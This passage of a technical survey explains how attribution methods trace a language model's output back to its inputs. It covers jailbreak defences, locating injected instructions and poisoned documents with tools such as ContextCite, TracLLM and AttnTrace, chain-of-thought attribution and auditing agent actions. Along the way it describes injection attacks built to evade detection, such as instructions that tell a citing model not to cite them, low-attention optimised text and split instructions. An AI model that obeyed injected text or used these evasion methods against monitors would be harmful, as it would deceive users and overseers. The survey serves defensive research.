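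Newer defences often adjust the model's internal states instead of the prompt, as *TERM* (2026) does. In a comparison in *SoK* (2026), the defence Hidden State Guard reduced the success rates of nine of the eleven attacks to nearly zero.

### Token Highlighter in ICX360

The ICX360 class computes the scores and returns them with the text. IBM's API reference lists no function for soft removal, so installing the toolkit does not protect a model against jailbreaks. A developer who wants the defence has to write the code that shrinks the embeddings.

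According to Wei and colleagues, the toolkit also lets the target be any text, including the model's own response, not just a sentence of agreement. When the target is the model's own response, Token Highlighter becomes an ordinary gradient method, and the prompt needn't be a jailbreak.

To score a word, phrase or sentence, ICX360 has three ways of combining its tokens' gradients:

- **`mean_norm`**, the default, averages the lengths of the gradients.
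- **`norm_mean`** averages the gradients first and then takes the length. Gradients that point in opposite directions cancel out.
- **`matrix`** squares every slope in the unit, adds them all up and takes the square root. Longer units tend to get higher scores.

The choice can change the ranking. In an invented example, one sentence has 16 tokens that each score 0.10, and another has four that each score 0.15. The default ranks the short sentence first, by 0.15 to 0.10. The `matrix` option ranks the long one first, by 0.40 to 0.30.

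Wei and colleagues demonstrate the default on a three-sentence role-play prompt. The sentence containing the request scores 0.190, the one assigning the model a role scores 0.152, and the one giving it a task scores 0.136. The highest score is only 1.4 times the lowest. In the Telford report, by contrast, C-LIME's top sentence scored 0.629 and several others scored less than 0.01.

These scores are too close to clearly identify any one sentence as the cause. If a user passed them to ICX360's colouring function, the lowest-scoring sentence would get 84% of the full colour strength. There is no reference value for a harmless sentence, so a user can't tell whether 0.190 is high.

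### What a high score means

In Wei and colleagues' example, the request itself gets the top score, not the role-play around it. The score is a length, so it is never negative and can't show whether the request made the model more or less likely to agree. The request may well have made agreement less likely, because developers train models to refuse such requests.

A gradient does contain information about direction, which the score discards. For a small change, the effect of shrinking a token's embedding on the log probability of agreement is approximately

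$$-(1-\beta)\; x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

The dot means multiplying each number in the embedding by its slope and adding the results. Suppose two tokens both have slopes of 0.3 and −0.4, so each scores 0.5. If the first token's embedding is (2, 1), the sum is 0.2, and shrinking the token with $\beta$ at 0.3 lowers the log probability by about 0.14. If the second token's embedding is (1, 2), the sum is −0.5, and the same shrinking raises the log probability by about 0.35. Token Highlighter would treat the two tokens identically, even though shrinking the second makes the model more willing to help.

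The defence's success on Vicuna suggests that many high-scoring tokens in jailbreak prompts make the model more likely to agree. But this is evidence only about the selected tokens as a group, because the researchers always weakened at least a quarter of the prompt at once and didn't test whether an individual token's score predicted its effect.

The choice of target sentence had little effect on the defence's results on Vicuna. Hu and colleagues tried two other openings, one of them just "Here is", and the success rate stayed between 14.2% and 14.5%. They didn't compare the highlighted tokens, though. Those could have differed between openings, which would matter to someone reading the highlights as an explanation.

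#### The highlighted examples

The only direct evidence Hu and colleagues give for the explanations is a few examples, including three prompts with a meaningless suffix and three that another model had rewritten. In the suffix prompts, every highlighted token was in the suffix. In the rewritten prompts, the highlights included phrases that gave the model a role, told a story or instructed it to begin by agreeing. These highlights plausibly explain how the jailbreaks worked.

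The suffix result is too consistent to be luck. If a suffix made up 20 of a prompt's 34 tokens, eight randomly chosen tokens would all fall inside it less than 1% of the time. But strange tokens near the end of a prompt might have steep gradients even if they did nothing to help the attack. Testing random suffixes that fail to jailbreak the model would show whether the highlights are specific to successful attacks.

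Harmless questions and plain harmful requests produced less informative highlights. Hu and colleagues found that the method picked out words such as "How", "What" and "Please", as well as question marks and full stops. This makes sense because the target sentence offers help, which is a fitting reply to a question or request. A highlighted word isn't a sign of an attack, since the method always highlights the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens in a prompt.

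The researchers recommend showing users the highlighted tokens when the protected model refuses a prompt, and describe them as the tokens most crucial to the refusal. But the scores measure how sensitive the model's *agreement* is to each token before soft removal. At most, the highlights show which tokens the defence weakened before the model refused. ICX360 doesn't apply soft removal, so its highlights can help explain a refusal only if the user chooses the refusal as the target text.

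IBM documents ICX360's perturbation-curve class only for MExGen's scores, so a user can instead run leave-one-out on the sentences, measuring how removing each one changes the log probability of the affirmation. For the three-sentence example, this takes four runs of the model, including one for the full prompt. The scores can be positive or negative, so they would show whether the role-play made the model more likely to help and whether the request made it less likely to. Captum can automate this test because it accepts any target text.

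## Tracing an injected instruction in the context

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page, email or document for a model to read as context. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user writes, an injection can control the answer without the user seeing the instruction. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page about a phone, and the summary includes a recommendation to buy a different brand. An investigator has the page, the request and the bad answer, and wants to find the passage that caused it.

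Contributive attribution suits this task because an injection can only do harm by changing the output. If a hidden sentence determined the answer, removing it should make the answer much less likely, so that sentence should get the highest score.

Asking a model to identify the malicious passage is riskier, because the attacker can write instructions for that model too. Wang and colleagues, who developed TracLLM, had GPT-4o cite the passages behind wrong answers caused by poisoned documents. On one dataset, 88% of the passages it cited were malicious, but this fell to 50% when the researchers added a sentence to each malicious passage asking the model not to cite it.

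### ContextCite's experiment

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random ablations, could find injected text. They used handwritten attacks and optimised ones, in which a program searches for tokens that make the model obey. Their paper states that the injected text was the most influential source more than 95% of the time for both types. The appendix gives these results:

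| Model | Type of attack | Cases | Ranked first | In the top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | Handwritten | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | Optimised | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | Optimised | 91 | 99% | 100% |

The claim is therefore wrong for handwritten attacks, although there were only 20 cases, and one more success would have brought the figure to 95%. For optimised attacks, it holds only if the two models' results are combined, and four-fifths of those cases come from Llama-3-8B.

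Both Phi-3-mini tests used Wikipedia articles. The handwritten injections were meant to make the model do various things, such as refuse a question, give false information or switch languages. The optimised ones were meant to make it refuse to summarise the article. The Llama-3-8B examples came from the test set of an earlier paper on optimised injections.

The paper excludes optimised attacks that failed. Only 22 of about 1,000 attempts worked on Phi-3-mini, compared with 91 of 100 on Llama-3-8B. The paper doesn't report whether all 20 handwritten attacks succeeded. Excluding failures makes sense for an investigator who already has a bad answer to explain, but the percentages therefore apply only to successful attacks.

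ContextCite can miss an injection that changes only a small part of the answer. In one case, the question was why a Japanese pool player was famous, and the injection told the model to mention ten-ball, a variety of pool. Most of the answer still came from the article, so ContextCite ranked an ordinary sentence above the injection. An investigator who spotted the error could run ContextCite on just the words about ten-ball.

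### Searching a long context with TracLLM

TracLLM and AttnTrace, two later systems with public code, are designed for contexts of 10,000 words or more. In their main tests, both divide long documents into 100-word passages and return the five that score highest.

TracLLM searches by repeated halving. With 200 passages, it works as follows:

1. It splits the context into eight groups of 25 passages and scores each group as a single unit.
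2. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups and discards the rest.
3. It halves each remaining group, scores the ten new groups and again keeps the best five.
4. It repeats this until each of the five groups is a single passage.

TracLLM takes at most six rounds and never compares more than ten groups of text at once. It scores each group by leave-one-out, by Shapley values estimated from 20 random orderings, and by how likely the answer is when that group is the only context. It then doubles the leave-one-out score and takes the highest of the three.

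When TracLLM estimates Shapley values, it also averages only the largest 20% of a group's contributions instead of all of them. A passage that works only in combination with another adds nothing in the orderings where it comes before the other, and including those orderings would lower its average. In one test with five poisoned documents, this change raised the precision of TracLLM's Shapley scores from 0.78 to 0.90. However, the scores no longer add up to the full effect of the context, so they are suitable only for ranking passages.

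### Following attention with AttnTrace

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of this searching with the model's attention weights. The paper identifies two problems with simply averaging the attention from the answer to every token in a passage. Attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, so averaging over the whole passage dilutes the signal. Attention also spreads out when several passages lead to the same answer. If five tokens are equally relevant, none can receive more than a fifth of the total.

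To solve the first problem, AttnTrace averages only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention. For the second, it draws 30 random subsets of the context, each with 40% of the passages, and scores the passages in each subset separately. A passage's final score is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{b=1}^{30} \mathbb{1}\big[C_t \in \mathcal{C}^{(b)}\big]\; e\big(\mathcal{C}^{(b)}, C_t\big)$$

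where $\mathcal{C}^{(b)}$ is the $b$-th subset and $e$ is the average attention to the top five tokens of passage $C_t$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the subset contains the passage and 0 if it doesn't. If an attacker has planted five copies of an instruction, a subset contains two of them on average, so they compete less for attention.

### Accuracy and running time

The table compares the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. In the injection test, the researchers inserted an instruction five times at random places in documents that averaged 11,000 words. In the other test, a RAG system retrieved 50 texts, typically including five that an attacker had written to support a false answer. Precision is the share of the five passages each method returned that were malicious.

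| Method | Injection: precision | Injection: seconds | Poisoned documents: precision | Poisoned documents: seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

AttnTrace was the most accurate and took less than a tenth as long as TracLLM. Leave-one-out did badly because deleting one copy of the instruction left four others in place. The researchers gave ContextCite 500 ablations to match TracLLM's compute. With its usual 32 or 64, it would be much faster, though probably less accurate.

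Testing each passage alone was as precise as TracLLM on injections and about 100 times faster. TracLLM's extra computation helps when malicious passages depend on each other. In a test on GPT-4o-mini with two injected texts that worked only together, TracLLM found 95% of them, while testing each passage alone found 14%. AttnTrace later matched TracLLM on a similar test in about a twentieth of the time.

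The injection test is also fairly easy, because the planted instruction contains both the question and the false answer. Ranking passages by semantic similarity to the answer matched ContextCite's precision of 0.72.

AttnTrace needs attention weights, which commercial services don't reveal, so Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to trace other models' answers. When each document contained three copies of the instruction, AttnTrace found 92% of the malicious passages behind GPT-5's answers, about the same share as for Llama's own answers. GPT-4o-mini also wrote a glowing review of an 18,350-word research paper that contained a hidden request for praise, and AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the passage with the request first. But the scores measure Llama's attention, so they could be wrong if the model that wrote the answer processed the context differently.

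### Attackers who know the method

TracLLM's developers address such attackers with a proof instead of a test. They assume either that the answer appears only when all the responsible passages are present, or that any one of them is enough to produce it. Under either assumption, TracLLM must return all the responsible passages if there are no more than five and the Shapley values are exact. The proof doesn't rule out an attack that evades TracLLM, because a passage in a real attack may only make the answer more likely, and TracLLM only estimates Shapley values.

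The AttnTrace paper tested the tool against malicious text optimised to produce a chosen answer while drawing as little attention as possible. The tool was limited to one of the model's layers to help the attacker. The attack still produced the chosen answer at least 94% of the time, but AttnTrace identified the malicious text in every successful case. When the text was optimised only for low attention, the attack succeeded much less often.

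This is encouraging, but the test covered only 50 questions, each with one malicious text and ten clean ones. As with Token Highlighter, the same researchers designed both the attack and the defense.

The researchers also split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them through the context. AttnTrace's top five passages included 77% to 87% of the malicious passages, depending on the dataset, and its top ten included 88% to 98%. GPT-4o-mini largely resisted this attack under normal conditions, so they had to remove the user's own instruction to make it work.

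### Tracing what an agent did

An AI agent can send emails or change files, so one injection may set off several actions, mixed in with legitimate ones. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the whole sequence from the agent's log. It uses a language model to work out which request or document led to each action, and compares the actions with what the user authorised. Starting from a known harmful action, it follows the unauthorised steps backwards and reports an injection if the trail ends at outside content. Otherwise, it doesn't report an attack, because the agent may have made a mistake.

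Yao and colleagues tested it on 600 successful attacks hidden among 9,000 ordinary actions. In 94% of cases, it found the exact log line where the malicious text entered. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) reports 64.5% for tracing agents' actions to their sources, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier-model baseline. The two tests use different tasks, so the figures don't show which system is better.

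### Why the top passage may be innocent

Every answer has a highest-scoring passage, whether or not there was an attack. Google's AI Overviews once advised a user to add glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of a joke on Reddit. When Wang and colleagues gave TracLLM the 303 comments from that discussion, it correctly ranked the joke first, but the joke wasn't meant as an attack. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, even when the article contained no injection. The top-scoring sentence described a protester setting himself on fire.

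Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers, and injections have taken over 100 of them. A tracing method ranks the injected passage first in 95 of those 100 cases. An investigator who treated the top passage in every answer as an attack would be right only 95 times out of 100,000. The method is 95% accurate when an injection has taken over the answer, but the chance that any given top passage is an injection is less than 0.1%.

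Running a detector on the top passage helps. Suppose it catches 85% of injections and wrongly flags 6% of innocent passages. The result depends on which answers the investigator checks:

| Answers checked | Taken over by injections | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100,000 | 100 | 81 | 5,994 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 that users reported as wrong | 100 | 81 | 54 | 60% |

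If users report every answer that an injected instruction took over, along with 900 ordinary mistakes, two in five alarms are still false (second row).

The detector's error rates in this example are close to some of those reported in the AttnTrace paper. The DataSentinel detector flagged every clean document when it read the whole text. When it read only AttnTrace's top three passages, it flagged 6% of clean documents and missed between 0% and 21% of successful attacks, depending on the attack type. Attribution therefore helps narrow down what a detector has to read, even though a high attribution score isn't evidence of an attack.

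Another possible check is to delete the passage and run the model again. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) does this to find the smallest piece of text whose removal stops the bad behaviour. A changed output confirms only that the passage influenced the answer, since deleting the source of a correct answer can change the output too.

The investigator also has to judge whether the passage was authorised to direct the model. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) treats this as a separate step after finding the text that guided an action. The wording alone may not be enough to decide, because attackers can disguise an instruction as ordinary text (*AttriGuard*, 2026), and genuine documents can contain instructions too. Yao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. The file may supply the payee and the amount, but it can't authorise the agent to do anything else.

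Poisoned documents need a different check because they may contain a false statement but no instruction. A detector that looks for instructions could easily miss them, so the investigator has to compare the statement with a source the attacker couldn't have changed.

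## Explaining an answer the model reasoned its way to

Attribution gets harder when a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. For example, given the prompt "A shop has 5 boxes of 12 pens. It sells 20 pens. How many pens are left?", a model might write "5 × 12 = 60 pens. 60 − 20 = 40, so 40 pens are left." The answer depends on all three figures in the prompt. But when the model writes its second sentence, it can use the 60 from its first instead of the 5 and the 12.

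The table illustrates leave-one-out with invented figures. Each figure is the drop in a sentence's log probability after removing one earlier sentence and keeping all the other text, including the model's own reasoning steps.

| Sentence removed | Drop for the first step | Drop for the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A shop has 5 boxes of 12 pens" | 9 | 0.5 |
| "It sells 20 pens" | 1 | 3.5 |
| "5 × 12 = 60 pens" (the first step) | – | 6 |

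A user who tries to explain the answer by scoring only the prompt gets scores of 3.5 for the sales and 0.5 for the boxes. The sales look seven times as important, although the model needed both to find the answer. ContextCite has the same difficulty explaining "He is 34 years old" when the model gave the year of birth in its previous sentence.

### Which question a score answers

According to Nguyen, an attribution score has no fixed meaning until the user specifies the question. The "Attribution Contract" lists five things to state: the number to explain (such as a log probability), what stays fixed, which output the number belongs to, how the model generates text, and which parts of the input can receive credit. The generation method matters because some models refine a whole text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right.

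The pens example gives different scores for three such questions:

| Question | Text explained | What can get credit | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What made the model write this sentence? | The answer | The prompt and the first step | Boxes 0.5, sales 3.5, first step 6 |
| What did the prompt add, given the first step? | The answer | The prompt | Boxes 0.5, sales 3.5 |
| What in the prompt led to the response? | Both sentences | The prompt | Boxes 9.5, sales 4.5 |

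Reading the first row as an answer about the prompt would be the self-attribution fallacy. Nguyen describes someone investigating an invented fact in a summary. Most of the credit goes to the words just before the error, so the person concludes that the source document didn't contribute to it. They might then try to fix how the model generates text, when the real cause was a passage in the document.

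Holding the earlier French words fixed works in the translation example because "Le chien est" doesn't indicate the dog's colour, so the model still has to get "noir" from "black". In the pens example, the model's first step already contains the result of the multiplication, so holding it fixed hides the influence of the boxes. Nguyen notes that such scores add up to the prompt's contribution given the earlier text, not to the model's total behaviour at that step.

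These choices also change which prompt tokens rank highest. In Nguyen's tests with Integrated Gradients, about half of the top five changed when earlier response tokens could no longer receive credit, and more than half changed when the method explained a token's probability instead of its log probability. The tests used answers of at most 16 tokens, so they don't show how large these effects are in long reasoning.

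Scores for the third question in the table do reflect the importance of the boxes. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) takes this approach, scoring each prompt word by how much removing it lowers the log probability of the whole chain of reasoning. The drawback is that every part of the response counts, whether or not it affected the answer. If the model also worked out the price of a box, the prompt sentence with the price would get a high score.

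Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, also explain a whole response, but they replace a prompt token instead of deleting it. Their score compares the response's probability under the real prompt with its average over every token $v$ that could stand in the same place:

$$A_i = \log\frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{v} P(v \mid p_{\text{rest}})\;P(r \mid p_{i \to v})}$$

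Here $r$ is the response, $p$ is the prompt, $p_{\text{rest}}$ is the prompt without token $i$, and $p_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with $v$ in its place. Replacements that fit the rest of the prompt get more weight. The score for "12" would therefore compare it mainly with other plausible box sizes, which avoids giving the model a sentence with a missing word. Computing the sum exactly, though, requires running the model for every token in its vocabulary, at every position in the prompt. Shilpika and colleagues tested the score on seven short prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. None of the prompts called for step-by-step reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about this problem.

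### Following influence through the steps with CAGE

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, introduced CAGE, a method that follows influence from the prompt through the model's own steps. It works as follows:

1. Use an existing attribution method to score each generated sentence against the prompt and all earlier generated sentences.
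2. Set negative scores to zero, then divide the others by their total so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1.
3. Treat the sentences as points in a graph, with arrows from earlier sentences to later ones. The influences are the arrows' weights.
4. For each path from a prompt sentence to the answer, multiply the weights along it. A prompt sentence's score is the total for all its paths.

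In the pens example, the influences on the first step are 0.9 from the boxes and 0.1 from the sales. The answer draws on three earlier sentences, with weights of 0.05 for the boxes, 0.35 for the sales and 0.6 for the first step. The final scores are

$$\text{boxes: } 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.59 \qquad \text{sales: } 0.35 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.41$$

The sentence about the boxes now scores higher than the one about the sales. A sentence about the price of a box would get a low score, because few paths would lead from the price calculation to the answer.

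For longer reasoning, let $W$ be the table of weights, with a row for each sentence and a column for each sentence that might have influenced it. The totals over all paths are

$$W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots = W(I - W)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $W$ covers paths with one arrow, $W^2$ covers paths with two, and so on. The sum is finite because every arrow points forward in the text. The paper also gives a formula for a single output that, taken literally, stops at two arrows, so anyone implementing CAGE should use the matrix version.

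Because the influences on every sentence add up to 1, the graph always attributes the whole answer to the prompt. This is misleading when the model relies on what it learned in training. If the prompt said "a gross of pens", the model would need to use the fact that a gross is 144, but the graph can't represent knowledge from training. Rescaling can also make trivial influences look large, since drops of 0.02 and 0.01 become weights of 0.67 and 0.33. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a picture of the model's internal computation. They found that without rescaling, values could grow uncontrollably along the paths, and negative scores could cancel out real influences.

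#### How CAGE performed

The researchers tested CAGE on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used three tasks:

- **Facts:** The prompt contains nine claims from Wikipedia, and the model has to list three of them.
- **Math:** The model solves word problems padded with copies of the sentence "Unrelated sentence."
- **MorehopQA:** The model combines facts from a long text and then reasons about the result. One question asks how many letters there are between the first and last letters of a film director's first name.

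The CAGE paper compares CAGE with the usual practice of adding up only the prompt's direct scores, using each of five attribution methods. On the maths problems, it measures coverage, which is the proportion of relevant sentences that get between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. If there are two relevant sentences, each counts if it gets between 25% and 75%. In the pens example, the direct scores give the boxes 12.5% and the sales 87.5%, so coverage is zero, while CAGE's scores give full coverage.

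The table averages the paper's results over the four models.

| Underlying method | Direct scores only | With CAGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Removal, measured by the change in all token probabilities | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| ReAGent (replaces text using another model) | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Removal, measured by log probability | 0.23 | 0.43 |

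CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and at most 134%. Most of the gain came from the last two methods, which had the lowest coverage without CAGE. Even with CAGE, on average more than half of the relevant sentences fell outside the target range.

Coverage also assumes that a model relies equally on every relevant sentence, which nobody has established, so the researchers compared perturbation curves for the output's probability as well. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11% on Facts and MorehopQA and 16% on Math.

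Nguyen's standard is that a test should measure the same output that the scores explain. Walker and Ewetz say they measure the probability of the "generation". If that includes the intermediate steps, the test favours CAGE, because the direct scores explain only the selected output. A fairer comparison would then include direct scores for the whole response. The paper also leaves out ContextCite and similar methods.

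A path through the graph can lead to a part of the prompt that isn't a source for the answer. In one example from the Facts task, the model listed facts 2, 3 and 5 from its prompt, and the researchers asked for an explanation of the last two. Direct scores credited facts 3 and 5. CAGE also credited fact 2, which the researchers consider an improvement because the model has to keep track of what it has already listed. But a reader who only wants to check facts 3 and 5 doesn't need fact 2.

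### Scoring every step

In the ICX360 paper, Wei and colleagues suggested treating a model's reasoning as additional context for its final response, so that a toolkit could explain the response in terms of the reasoning as well as the prompt. Captum users can already do this by hand. They can put the problem and the model's reasoning steps in the prompt, make the answer the target text, and see which step scores highest. They can then make that step the target and score the problem's influence on it.

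Two of ICX360's developers later helped to automate the scoring. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduced AttriCoT, which scores how much each step and each part of the answer depends on everything before it. It deletes each unit of the prompt and response in turn, and a single run measures the effect of that deletion on all the later units. A 10-sentence problem with a 40-unit response has 1,180 pairs to score, but AttriCoT needs only about 50 runs. It then fits a linear model to the results. With one deletion at a time and no penalty on the weights, the fit reproduces the leave-one-out scores.

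The evaluation of AttriCoT covered four reasoning models and five datasets, using perturbation curves for each unit's log probability. The closest competitor was Thought Anchors, which also removes one sentence at a time but measures the change in all token probabilities. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, AttriCoT beat the better version of Thought Anchors by 3% to 19%, depending on the model, and the best ranking from a prompted language model by 41% to 131%. The test suits AttriCoT because AttriCoT's scores are also drops in log probability. Doubling the number of runs to include pairs of deletions improved the GSM8K results by less than 1%.

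Leave-one-out's problem with repeated facts is likely to be common here, because reasoning models often restate their figures. If the response to the pens problem included "Check: 40 + 20 = 60" and then a final line, "Answer: 40", the 40 would appear twice before that line. Deleting either mention would have little effect on the final line, so both could score close to zero.

AttriCoT also shows how models' reliance on the prompt changes as they reason. The prompt's influence, relative to that of the model's own earlier text, was highest at the start and fell as the reasoning developed. It generally rose again to a peak between half and four-fifths of the way through the response, and this peak came later on harder problems. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues suggest that models return to the question to check an answer they have reached, but the researchers have not yet confirmed this.

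Tracing influence through written steps is useful only if those steps affect the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting hints into models' reasoning to steer them away from an item they nearly always included in their answers. Two Qwen models then included the item less than 15% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 included it in 26% of cases with extreme hints and 44% with plausible ones.

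A step can also justify an answer the model has already settled on. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. The paper suggests that giving the answer away in a hint makes the model more likely to justify it afterwards, while with a subtler hint the reasoning contributes to the answer. Deleting the hint but keeping the reasoning may not distinguish these cases, because a convincing justification makes the answer likely by itself.

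### Agents and tool results

An AI agent's history contains the user's requests, the agent's notes, its tool calls and their results. A tool result from many steps ago might affect the next action only through a note the agent wrote about it, much as the boxes affect the answer through the first step.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the history to the model one item at a time and record how the log probability of the agent's action changes. The score for item $i$ is the gain when it appears:

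$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1})$$

where $a$ is the action and $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ are the items in the history. They then score the sentences in the highest-scoring items by adding the probability drop and the probability hold, the two measures in SelfCite's reward.

In one case, an agent instructed to discourage expensive purchases recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring item was an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid off, and the highest-scoring sentence in that message was about the laptop helping them earn $800. In another case, the agent read an internal memo to answer two questions. The user's request scored highest, but the tool result also scored highly, and its highest-scoring sentences contained the two answers.

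These scores depend on the order of the history. Suppose it takes both a memory that refunds earn high ratings and a customer's complaint about a delay to make an agent issue a refund. Whichever item comes second gets nearly all the credit. If two items instead repeat the same information, the first gets nearly all the credit. A Shapley value would average over all possible orders, while this method uses only the one that occurred.

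Qian and colleagues compared sentence-scoring methods on eight agent histories. The combined drop and hold score ranked a correct sentence first in 94% of cases, compared with 81% for both ContextCite and leave-one-out. The exact percentages match 15 and 13 successes out of 16, so the difference may be only two cases. A sentence counted as correct if all five human annotators thought it had probably contributed, so the comparison tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

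*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test set of more than 1,300 labelled agent histories, covering ordinary actions, unsafe actions and refusals. In each history, annotators marked one primary item that they judged to be the root cause. Some histories of unsafe actions also have a labelled chain of items that helped the cause take effect, so a method can be scored separately on finding the origin of an action and on finding the steps in between.

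Even the source of an action can depend on what is asked about it. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The airline's policy and the user's confirmation explain why it cancelled, but the reservation number came from the user's original request. The paper's method therefore takes a question as well as an action. It uses gradients from a small separate model to find what favoured the action over an alternative that omits the detail being asked about, such as the reservation number. It also gives more weight to text related to the question.

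To check that the question mattered, the researchers changed it while keeping the history and action the same. They measured the reciprocal rank of the correct source, which is 1 if the source comes first, 0.5 if it comes second and so on. The average was 0.67 with the original question, 0.51 with a vague one and 0.36 with a question about something else. ContextCite ranked sources less well overall, but it had no access to the question. A user can partly make up for this by asking ContextCite to explain only the reservation number in the agent's action.

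## How far the scores can be trusted as explanations

A removal score measures how much removing text from a prompt changes the probability of a response. Calling that score an explanation requires further argument. Several objections apply to nearly every method in the toolkits, and the evidence against some of them is stronger than against others.

### Unnatural prompts

A typical ContextCite ablation gives the model an article with half its sentences missing. If the response then becomes less likely, the cause may be the missing information, or the model may be reacting to a text that reads oddly. Shilpika and colleagues note that deleting tokens can shift a prompt away from what the model normally sees, which is why many programs replace them with a placeholder.

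Results from earlier sections suggest that the oddity matters little for whole sentences. In the Telford report, six of the eight sentences scored 0.03 or less, while the other two scored more than 0.5. If a gap alone disturbed the model, every sentence would have a substantial score.

ContextCite deletes more text at once, so the model may react to the gaps themselves as well as to the missing content. However, nearly all its ablations remove about half the text, so a general reaction to gaps would lower all the results by a similar amount. The regression would put most of that shared effect in its constant $b$, not in the sentence weights.

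Masking single words is more of a problem. When Goethals and colleagues masked "to" in a headline, the underscore that replaced it may have caused the change in the stories. Replacing a word with another that fits would avoid the gap, but LIME-LLM and the study by Monteiro Paes and colleagues found different results with this approach, and the new word can change the response by itself.

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses a third option, which keeps every word in the prompt but changes the attention mask so that no other position can attend to the hidden token. This creates no odd wording, but it requires access to the model's internals, and the model probably wasn't trained with tokens hidden this way.

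Another solution is to compare real inputs instead of damaged ones. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of cases from existing datasets, such as two heart patients who differ in at most two features. They found that an earlier method, which edited cases, produced medically inconsistent descriptions of breast cancer patients. Real pairs work well for patient records, but someone with a single news article is unlikely to find a nearly identical one that lacks only sentence 12.

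### Testing removal by removal

Trinh and colleagues object that the top-$k$ log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score both remove text, as do the methods they are meant to evaluate. Leave-one-out is the extreme case because its score is the drop from a single removal.

White-box methods can have the same advantage. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that value zeroing, one of Inseq's methods, should in theory be unbeatable on a deletion test that tracks the output's probability. The paper instead counts how often the predicted class changes, which weakens the advantage. Other recent work keeps the usual tests. For example, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses both the top-$k$ drop and the linear datamodeling score.

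These tests still have some value. A high removal score implies that deleting the text will affect the output, and deleting it tests this directly. New random ablations can also show that a set of scores is wrong. But no test of this kind can show whether the effect of removal is what the user wanted to know.

A more independent test is to plant text with a known effect and check whether the method finds it, as Wang and colleagues did with TracLLM. The results can differ greatly from those of a removal test, since leave-one-out did badly at finding repeated instructions in the later AttnTrace comparison. However, planted instructions tend to be blunt, so a method that finds them may still miss subtler influences.

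Trinh and colleagues propose judging the scores by whether the model gets the answer right. They begin with the gain from the context, which is the model's accuracy with all the passages minus its accuracy with none. They then measure how much of that gain survives when the model sees only the top-scoring passage, and how much disappears when that passage is missing. These are their results for Llama-3-8B:

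| Method | Gain kept with only the top passage | Gain lost without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TracLLM | 50% | 75% |
| ContextCite | 38% | 38% |
| AttriBoT | 25% | 38% |
| TokenShapley | 46% | 6% |

TracLLM does best here, but AttriBoT comes first when the test uses the top two passages, and ContextCite when it uses the top three. These changes in order may be due to chance. Every figure for the first three methods is a rounded multiple of one eighth, which suggests that the model answered only about eight more questions correctly with the context than without it. If so, a single question could change a result by 12 or 13 percentage points.

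This test also removes text, so it isn't fully independent. Its advantage is that it ignores changes in probability that leave the answer correct.

### Scores that change

Leave-one-out and gradient methods have no random step, so they should give nearly the same scores each time for the same response. ContextCite, LIME and sampled Shapley values depend on which perturbations the program randomly draws. Researchers usually report average accuracy over many examples, which is a poor guide to how much one user's scores would change on a second run.

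In the earlier example of an answer that needs two sentences, the ideal linear score for each sentence was 2. Even if the linear model included only those two sentences, its estimate of each score from 32 random ablations would have a standard deviation of about 0.35, because the model treats the interaction between the sentences as noise. With 256 ablations, the standard deviation would be about 0.13. Sentences with similar scores can therefore easily swap ranks between runs. Running ContextCite again with new ablations is a simple way to check for this, though it doubles the computation.

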